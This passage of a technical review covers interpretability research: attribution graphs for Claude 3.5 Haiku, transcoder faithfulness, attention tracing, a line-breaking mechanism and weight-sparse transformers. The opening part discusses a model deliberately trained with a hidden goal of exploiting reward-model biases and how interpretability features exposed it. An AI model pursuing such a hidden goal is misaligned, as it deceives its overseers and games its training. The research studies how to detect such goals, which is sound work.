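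One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short chats tested, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts without chat formatting. Suppressing the bias-related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. In an answer about law schools, the model went on to recommend calling 911 in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

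The same features explained less when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Most of the influence came through other routes, probably because the model had been trained directly to recommend chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The researchers knew the goal before they looked, and the transcoder's training data included the invented documents, so the result doesn't show that the method would have found a goal nobody suspected.

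Attribution graphs also help to explain one of Haiku's mistakes. In chats, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. By changing these features, Lindsey and colleagues could make Haiku answer as if it had information it lacked. They also studied a hallucination in which Haiku named the wrong paper when asked for one by a particular author, and found some evidence that the author's name was familiar enough to suppress the default. This is a plausible explanation of one error after the fact, but the researchers did not use it to predict which new questions Haiku would get wrong.

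### How much of the computation the graphs include

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes that they chose for revealing something interesting, and they call the sample biased. Even these examples, they say, show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The completeness score, which is different from circuit completeness, is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

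The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each step of a five-step chain, the completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

For one example sentence in the 18-layer model, the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. These figures suggest that cross-layer transcoders produce much better graphs, but also that about 39% of the influence on the answer in the cross-layer graph started in error nodes.

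Later work has improved the scores only modestly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B that allocate a fixed total number of active features across layers, according to where they are most useful. Over 100 prompts, their graphs averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.897 and 0.589 for a transcoder of the type Anthropic used. The middle layers were the hardest to imitate. When every layer had the same number of active features, the transcoder left more than 40% of the variation in the MLP outputs of layers 15 to 19 unexplained.

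The diagrams in the case studies contain less than the full graphs that these scores describe. In one example, pruning at the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87. The researchers then select and group nodes by hand. They chose not to score the resulting diagrams because these omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem. So there is no score comparable to the IOI circuit's 87%, and nobody knows how well Haiku would answer the Dallas prompt with only the groups in the diagram.

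On unusual inputs, errors can hide nearly all of the mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but not what had activated them.

### Which interventions could have failed

Error nodes make the replacement model match the original on a given prompt, but two models can give the same output and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared the graphs with the effects of removing features from the original model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. That is good for a method that was not fitted to these experiments, but it leaves many individual connections uncertain.

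Researchers also made the same changes to the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects at later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The two models then diverged considerably with each further layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. An explanation that runs through many layers is therefore less reliable than one that covers a few.

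Some interventions agree with the graph by construction. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. To suppress A, the researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values calculated in advance. Within those layers, B responds according to the same fixed weights that they used to draw the connection from A to B. If the chosen layer is the one where B reads its input, agreement is guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues say direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The test is informative only when C or the final word responds, because these effects depend on the real model's later layers.

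By this standard, the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is strong evidence, but a drop in "Texas" features after suppressing "Dallas" may not be. Lindsey and colleagues also consider effects on the model's output the most important validation. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which reduces the risk of fitting their explanation to the results.

But the tests are fairly coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer enough, so they have to set them to a negative multiple of their original value. They also freeze the attention patterns during these tests. The results mostly confirm that the graph has the right direction for a group's effect on the answer, not the right size.

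### When attention contains the answer

Freezing the attention patterns works well when the interesting computation takes place in the MLPs, but when it takes place elsewhere, the graph can omit it entirely. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Its graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. This behavior is called induction. Researchers had already partly explained it in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

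Attribution graphs have the same problem with multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in the question. The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer. The team found features that were active on correct answers and affected the output, but could only guess how attention used them. One possibility was a binding ID that links "B" to "1945".

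In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention. Before rescaling, the score that determines how much a head attends from one position to another is qᵀMk, where q and k are the residual streams at the two positions and M is a fixed matrix for that head. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

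score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ · uᵢᵀMvⱼ + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the position it attends to. The largest terms show which pairs of features most increase the head's attention from the first position to the second. The researchers call this QK attribution, after the query and key vectors that heads compare. They also measure how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

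Separating the heads' contributions required replacing the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. The drawback is that connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, which may make a graph more specific to its prompt.

For "Aunt Sally", some heads at the first "Sally" attend to a title before a name and mark the name as an aunt's. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend both to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads compare, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but on less than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention, which suggests that self-repair accounts for much of the difference.

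For the question about the war, the relevant heads tend to attend to answers marked by "correct answer" features, more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and activating them on A or C moved Haiku's answer toward the activated option. Lieberum and colleagues had left this step unexplained in Chinchilla.

The method also revealed an unexpected way in which Haiku judges whether a statement such as "The color of a banana is yellow" is true. Some attention heads attend from the colour to the banana when the two fit together, and others do so when they don't. Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads compare changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads respond in the same way to correct and incorrect sums.

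Three gaps remain:

- A head's attention to one position depends on the scores at all the others. The method calculates these scores but doesn't automatically identify which competing positions matter.
- The induction account ignores word order. If a text named two aunts, the model would presumably need it to choose between them.
- Error nodes still hide how the "correct answer" features arise. The graph suggests that they combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but the researchers could not trace the inputs from the question.

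### When a transcoder learns a different method

The deepest objection is that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs perfectly while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), from Anthropic, gives an example. The original model takes the absolute value of each number in its input, and a transcoder normally learns to do the same. When Olah repeated one input in the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognises this input and outputs the memorised answer, although the original model treats it like any other. Memorising reduced the number of active features, which the training rewards.

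The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* makes a more specific criticism, using a toy model with four inputs and two layers. The model's first layer compares a with b and c with d, and its second layer checks whether both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. A graph built from this transcoder would therefore show the model's two-step computation as a single step.

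The training objective encourages this because having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature later adds more. The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits, but Zhuo and colleagues did find a pattern that fits this explanation. In their transcoder for Qwen3-8B, the third layer had 13.8 active features per token, more than its difficulty would suggest, while the last layer had only 0.9.

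One reply is that a single layer can compute the toy function correctly, so the shortcut should matter only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The critics answer that a graph should show how the model reached its output, and that readers can't tell from a graph that skips steps whether the model reasoned or memorised. Olah argues that transcoders have limited room to diverge from the model because they must match it after every layer, just as two sorting programs that match after every operation are probably the same program. But this constraint is weaker when a feature can write to many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that layer-skipping connections increase the risk of divergence, and gave an example in which chains of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce one another disappear from the graph.

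As a possible remedy, Olah also tested penalising the transcoder when small changes to the input affect its output differently from how they affect the original model's. The penalty removed the memorising feature in the toy example. Olah describes the work as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition would make the comparison less clear.

The criticism matters for the Dallas example because a transcoder that skips steps would produce a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku may well have memorised such a link, but the graph alone is weak evidence for it. Swapping Texas for California gives evidence from Haiku itself for the two-step route.

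### A test on the greater-than task

Researchers can also check the method by applying it to a mechanism they already partly understand. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and compared the features with the neurons in the known greater-than circuit.

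The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments behind the original circuit. Several of the most influential ones respond just before larger numbers in ordinary text and promote later years. But the overall picture was less tidy than the original:

- The feature with the strongest effect on "18" promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year.
- Another influential feature contributes only when the starting year is 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison.
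- One of the more influential features promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, the opposite of what the task requires.
- Some features promote even numbers or multiples of five, which has no obvious use here.

This could mean that the transcoder splits one general mechanism into many special cases. It could also result from the test, because Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect in isolation, whereas Hanna and colleagues had averaged over many prompts. Goodfire suggests that averaging might remove some of the distracting features. The graph partly succeeded in finding the relevant parts, but someone who had only this graph would have had trouble recognising the simple pattern that Hanna and colleagues described.

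### What the studies do and do not establish

The interventions on Haiku and the hidden-goal model give good evidence for the following:

- On the Dallas prompt, Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step, and changing the state changes the answer.
- On some poems, Haiku represents a possible last word before it starts the line, and this influences both the ending and the words leading up to it.
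- When adding 36 and 59, Haiku handles the last digit and the approximate total by partly separate routes, and it uses one of the same features to predict a date in a citation.
- In the model with a hidden goal, features for reward-model biases are active in ordinary chats and help to cause some of the biased answers.
- On a few prompts, particular pairs of features cause attention heads to look at the right word or the right option.

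The studies do not establish:

- how Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Texas", or how it determines that 1945 is the correct option;
- how much of each answer comes from the route in the diagram and how much from shortcuts, error nodes and parts that the researchers left out;
- that every connection in a graph also exists in Haiku;
- how often Haiku uses these mechanisms on other prompts, or which prompts it will get wrong;
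- that a model is free of a dangerous goal or plan because its graphs don't show one. Lindsey and colleagues say that there is a significant chance their method would miss it.

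## Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most attribution-graph studies of Haiku explain its answer to a single prompt. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began with a graph and went on to a much longer study of how Haiku starts new lines at the right place in text with a fixed line width. Their account is the best candidate so far for a complete mechanism in a production model.

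Many emails, court rulings and source-code files limit each line to a fixed number of characters, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict the line breaks. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but Haiku receives only a list of token numbers, which don't show how long each token is.

In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The line already has 42 characters, which leaves 8, and the next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 including the space before it. Haiku predicts a newline with a probability of 0.79. A second prompt gives the atomic number as 50, so the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 characters, and Haiku writes it on the same line. To get both right, Haiku needs the number of characters already on the line, the limit, and the length of the next word.

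The researchers also removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. This gave them much of the control of a template while keeping the text ordinary. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. Many of the measurements are averages over this collection, so they depend less on any one prompt than the Dallas graph does.

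### A curve for the count

After Haiku's second layer, a weighted sum of the activations predicts the number of characters since the last newline very accurately (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). However, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages lay along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. The paper's title refers to curves like this one as "manifolds".

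The researchers argue that a curve is a good compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be either too close together to tell apart or spread over an enormous range, most of which the model's normalisation steps would remove. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would keep them all distinct but use up 150 dimensions. On a tightly bent curve in six dimensions, neighbouring counts are similar and distant ones are mostly easy to distinguish, although the bending makes some counts far apart on the curve slightly similar again.

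Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, with two or three active at a time. For example, one responds mainly to counts of 35 to 55 and another to counts of 45 to 65. The curve is a simpler description of the same representation.

### Why many heads share the counting

The vector for each token already contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a count, and each head makes only a rough estimate.

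One head in the first layer attends only to the last newline for about the first four tokens of a line. The line is still short at that point, so the head's output points towards character counts of 5 to 20. The head then gradually spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the newline, and its output points towards a count of about 40. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are shorter than average and raises it if they are longer.

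This head can't distinguish a line of 10 tokens from one of 20, because it gives the newline no attention in either case. Other heads switch in the same way at different distances from the newline, and together they cover the whole line.

The curve's shape also requires several heads. A head can only mix its inputs in different proportions, so each first-layer head's output follows a nearly straight line. If one head's output moves east during the first eight tokens and another's moves north during the next eight, their sum follows a path with a corner. With more heads, the path becomes a curve. Second-layer heads refine this rough curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

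### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores each line's width at the newline that ends it, on a curve like the one for the count. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads then compare the two curves.

A simplified version with a circle shows how this works. Suppose that each character takes up 2° of the circle, so a width of 50 is at 100° and a count of 42 is at 84°. A head that rotates every count by 16° lines up 42 with 50. For a count i and a width k, the similarity is

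cos(2°·(k − i) − 16°)

which depends only on k − i, the number of characters left. The same head therefore also lines up 62 with 70, and detects the approaching end of a line of any width. This wouldn't work if Haiku stored both numbers along straight lines. Comparing them would then amount to multiplying them, and 42 × 50 gives no sign that the line is nearly full.

In Haiku's residual stream, the directions for counts and widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions so that their similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Near the end of a line, the head therefore attends strongly to the newline. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

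One boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain. On the circle, a head tuned to 11 remaining characters would give the same score with 5 left as with 17, and one of Haiku's boundary heads does give similar outputs at those two distances. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others. Haiku has sets of about three, each tuned to different distances, and their summed output distinguishes all the distances that matter.

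The IOI account leaves some attention patterns unexplained, but the boundary heads' weights show why they attend to the newline and when.

### Break or continue

Late in the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so they act like the two coordinates of a point on a graph. The aluminum prompt is at (8, 9) and the tin prompt is at (8, 4). The straight line where the two numbers are equal separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't, so later components only have to determine which side a point is on.

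Gurnee and colleagues built a flat boundary of this kind in three dimensions and applied it to real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, which means it would rank a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word.

The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt is consistent with this account. Its most influential feature is active when the next word would make the line too long. The two strongest inputs to that feature are a "say aluminum" feature and one that detects the approaching end of the line. Haiku doesn't seem to check every possible next word in this way. If it simply gave the newline the probability of every word that wouldn't fit, its other predictions would match those for the same text without line breaks, but they are quite different.

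### Tests on Haiku itself

In the first test, the researchers took one early layer and removed the dimensions that contain the count. Haiku's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. Haiku therefore depends on these dimensions for line breaking and little else in this text.

The researchers also changed the count directly. At the last two tokens of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different count. This changed whether Haiku broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the count. Later in the model, replacing the number of characters left had a similar effect. Like the swap of Texas for California, these interventions give evidence from Haiku itself.

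In the third test, the researchers used the account to predict a mistake. They found that in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@". Files that record code changes use this string as a marker, and it can make sense to restart the count there. If the heads do this, "@@" should disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and Haiku no longer favoured the newline.

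To check whether the effect was specific to "@@", the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability moderately but left it as the top prediction. A few, mostly strings that resemble code, such as ">>" and "}}", had a large effect. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. "@@" also misled Haiku when the researchers asked it directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

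This explanation led the researchers to a new kind of error that nobody would have guessed from the task, and few explanations of language models have passed such a test. But the inputs were artificial, and the researchers did not test whether the explanation predicts the mistakes Haiku makes on ordinary wrapped text.

### Which steps remain unexplained

The second condition for a complete mechanism is that it explains every step from input to output. The table applies it to each step.

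| Step | Explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Token lengths | Where Haiku stores them | Little of importance |
| Character count | How attention heads build it | What the MLPs add, and how Haiku allows for errors in the count |
| Line width | Where Haiku stores each line's width | How it combines the widths of several lines |
| Characters left | Which heads compare the curves, and how | Little of importance |
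| Next word | Which features represent it | How Haiku chooses it |
| Decision | Why a flat boundary is enough | Words of several tokens, and cases with several likely words |

Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis of the character count because attention heads affect the count about four times as much. This simplification is reasonable, but it omits part of the computation. The count is also imprecise. Classifiers trained to identify it after the second layer are typically off by about five characters, while "aluminum" is too long for the line by only one. Later layers make the count more precise, but the researchers did not study how Haiku handles the remaining uncertainty.

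The aluminum prompt also shows why the line width is hard to determine. Its first line has 49 characters and had no room for the next word, "the", so that line alone is consistent with any limit from 49 to 52. Adding "aluminum" would bring the last line to 51 characters, which fits only if the limit is 51 or 52. Haiku strongly predicts a newline, so it must infer a width somehow. It might use the longest line so far or an average that gives more weight to recent lines, but the researchers did not investigate which. They also did not study documents whose line width changes, or special cases such as links and footnotes.

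To choose "aluminum", Haiku has to recall the name of the element with atomic number 13. The account takes the result of this factual recall as a feature without explaining how Haiku gets it. Google DeepMind's team failed to explain the same kind of lookup in Pythia-2.8B. Choosing the word is arguably a separate behaviour, which an account of line breaking may take as given. Even then, gaps remain in the explanation of the line width and the final decision.

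The faithfulness tests for the IOI circuit measured how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces by itself, but no published test does this for the line-breaking account. The AUC of 0.91 doesn't measure this, because it was calculated by applying a boundary to activations that the whole model had computed, and comparing the result with the correct answer instead of Haiku's own prediction.

The account does better on the other conditions. It states the behaviour and the inputs clearly, and the "@@" test partly meets the requirement to predict failures. The account also partly meets the requirement to hold on new inputs. The mechanism was first found on one prompt and also applies across many texts and widths, but the researchers tested the effect of replacing the count only on the aluminum prompt.

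### The same geometry in open models

Other groups can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public, but they have looked for the same curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found smooth curves for the count in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, usually in somewhat later layers than in Haiku. In Llama-3.1-8B, three dimensions captured 97% of the variance. The study included no interventions.

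Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing three dimensions that contain the curve made its line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained the model to place its counts closer to an ideal helix, without ever training it on the correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must have helped mainly through changes outside those three dimensions. Nobody has published the equivalent test for Haiku.

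The comparison between two curves also appears in other tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whose output grows as a sentence approaches a requested number of words. When the target was instead the length of earlier strings in the prompt, these heads compared position and target length on aligned curves, much as Haiku's boundary heads do. Copying activations from a prompt with shorter strings made the model end a new string earlier. The heads also seem to be active near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

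Not every ordered quantity is represented this simply. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined three open models and found nearly one-dimensional structure for bracket nesting depth and table columns. Indentation generally needed more dimensions, and the size of numbers in text showed no coherent curve. After intervening on the models, they tested whether a classifier could still read the quantities, but not whether the models' behaviour changed.

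### Natural tasks and known quantities

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is so clear because Haiku does the task so well. Line breaking is common in training data, and they point out that even tiny models can do it with enough context. They recommend studying tasks that are natural for a language model rather than tasks that seem natural to researchers.

T-Tech's results give this some support and suggest that what counts as natural depends on the training data. GPT-2 models of all sizes predicted no more than 20% of the newlines correctly, while Pythia-410M, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2 model, predicted 64%. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to the models' training data but did not test this directly. GPT-2 small, the subject of the most famous circuit, therefore performs poorly on the task that researchers have explained best in a production model.

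But researchers can't always explain how a model does a natural, well-learned task. They still can't explain the lookup in factual recall, for example. The mechanism they understand best in any trained network is the one for modular addition, which isn't a natural task at all. In line breaking, as in modular addition, researchers can state the relevant quantities exactly and vary them at will. They can wrap a text to any width and label every token with the true character count of the line so far. They have no comparable way to produce 150 known levels of how suspicious a request is.

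Even with known quantities, the work was slow. The researchers first tried using only probing and patching, and made little progress. They had not realised that the count and the line width were separate quantities, or that Haiku stored the width only at newlines. They used the features to work out where to look, but dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and the researchers understood their roles only after running tests on the specially wrapped text.

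The researchers call the difficulty of working with so many features a "complexity tax". A correct graph can still break a simple computation into many small pieces. Describing the count as a curve reduced this difficulty, but they warn that the approach takes a lot of researcher time and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody can express as a number. They call their study an existence proof more than a general recipe, and say the field needs methods that find such structures automatically.

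## Models trained to have simpler circuits

Gurnee and colleagues had to piece together the mechanism for line breaking from dozens of features in a model that nobody had designed to be interpretable. One suspected reason this was hard is that ordinary models are dense. Nearly all their weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and, because of superposition, takes part in many unrelated computations. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tested this explanation by training transformers with very few connections and checking whether their circuits were smaller.

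### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 but are trained only on Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They begin with a dense model and gradually reduce the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if later steps make it large enough, so the model also learns which connections to have. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

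One component, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, stays dense. It saves the sparse weights from memorising common pairs of tokens. The training text is also easier than usual. OpenAI's language models generated it, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are deliberately simple and repetitive.

The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

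The parts of these circuits are much finer than attention heads. A node is one neuron or one channel, which is a single entry in the residual stream or in one of the vectors that an attention head compares or copies. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node gets an on-off switch that applies to all prompts and token positions, and an optimiser sets the switches to minimise

task loss + λ · (number of nodes switched on)

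where λ determines how much a smaller circuit is worth. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over all the training text. This search found far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their estimated effect on the loss.

### Closing a Python string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, so after `print("hello` a model should choose `")` over `')`. One sparse model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges.

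| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Two residual channels | One marks the token `("`, the other marks `('` |
| First neuron, in the first MLP | Detects an opening quotation mark of either type |
| Second neuron, in the same MLP | Positive for a double mark, negative for a single one |
| Key channel of a later attention head | Reads the first neuron's output, so the head attends to the opening mark |
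| Value channel of the same head | Reads the second neuron's output, so the head copies the type of mark |
| One more residual channel | Carries the type to the final token and raises the matching answer |

Suppose, with invented numbers, the opening mark has an attention score of 5 and the four other tokens have scores of 0. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of the attention. If the copied value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark, the head outputs 0.97 for a double mark, which favours `")`, and −0.97 for a single mark, which favours `')`.

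The head's query, which the final token supplies, is roughly constant. To check this, the researchers fixed the query at one value across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's contribution.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit's connections as sufficient and necessary. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete only the circuit.

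The string circuit is much smaller than the IOI circuit. It uses one channel for attending, one for copying, and two neurons. The IOI circuit contains 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and every MLP stays active without being explained. But closing a string is an easier task than IOI, and the sparse model only had to learn Python.

This circuit comes closest of any in a language model to the working standard for a complete mechanism. It explains both why the head attends where it does and what the MLP computes. But the evidence is mostly about one kind of prompt. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the model, and only some of the nodes keep the same meaning in other code.

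### Fooling the model with a long list

The researchers also worked out how a sparse model selects `]` or `]]` to close a list. The model detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head uses a high average to identify a nested list. The researchers were able to predict the model's mistakes from this account.

Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and a flat list for a nested one if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. The full model made both mistakes. Lengthening the list also caused the first mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets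 in a similar way.

This is good evidence on the third condition, predicting failures, but the explanation is less tidy than the one for strings. The researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The simplified circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The circuit uses seven attention channels across the two heads. The researchers describe this computation as only partly interpretable. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

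### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. This is strong evidence that dense connections are a cause of large circuits.

When the total number of parameters stayed the same, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved the predictions. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

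According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the two models whose circuits the researchers worked out by hand have 118 million and 475 million parameters, most of them zero. The researchers could not scale the models far beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters without losing interpretability. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe such scaling as a challenge.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this gap comes from hardware, since an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Better software would help, but the researchers argue that even specialised chips could not close the gap, because scattered weights need more wiring than regular blocks. They do not expect sparse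 models ever to match the most capable dense ones. Leo Gao, who led the project, writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

Later work has looked for interpretable structure at a finer level or tried to obtain it more efficiently. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many MLP neurons are active at once instead of how many weights are nonzero. This also produced compact circuits, and moderately widening the model made up for extreme sparsity.

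### Can a small circuit be wrong?

The OpenAI researchers used a stricter form of mean ablation than Wang and colleagues, whose averages over IOI prompts still contained the information that a name was needed. The OpenAI researchers averaged over all kinds of Python code, which leaves no such information in the average, so the circuit has to supply whatever the task requires.

Causal scrubbing is an even stricter test, because it replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with their values on other inputs instead of one fixed average. In early tests, this was much harder for the sparse circuits to pass. Causal scrubbing also requires that activations with the same meaning be interchangeable. The researchers tested a version of this requirement by forcing every node to take only two values, and the circuits for some tasks passed.

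In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori found more serious problems. Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. He then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a clause about a boy with "is" and a clause about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn it. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

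Another test used a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should predict "him". The search for circuits used only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero, so they must have been relying on the second name.

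Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, but concedes that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would also have required about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training. The OpenAI circuits for strings and brackets have better support, because the researchers also checked what the nodes do by patching and, for brackets, caused the full model to make mistakes. The 16-fold difference in size is supported only by the automatic search, and nobody has reported whether it would hold under a stricter test.

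### Bridges to a dense model

An explanation of a sparse model applies only to that model. To learn about an existing dense model, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model connected to it by "bridges". Before every attention and MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction. Training penalises poor translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their output and the dense model's.

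A researcher can then change one understandable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. The team tried this twice, both times on a dense model with four layers:

- They changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.
- They changed a channel that marks lines starting with words such as `if` or `while`, which end in a colon. After `return True`, the dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

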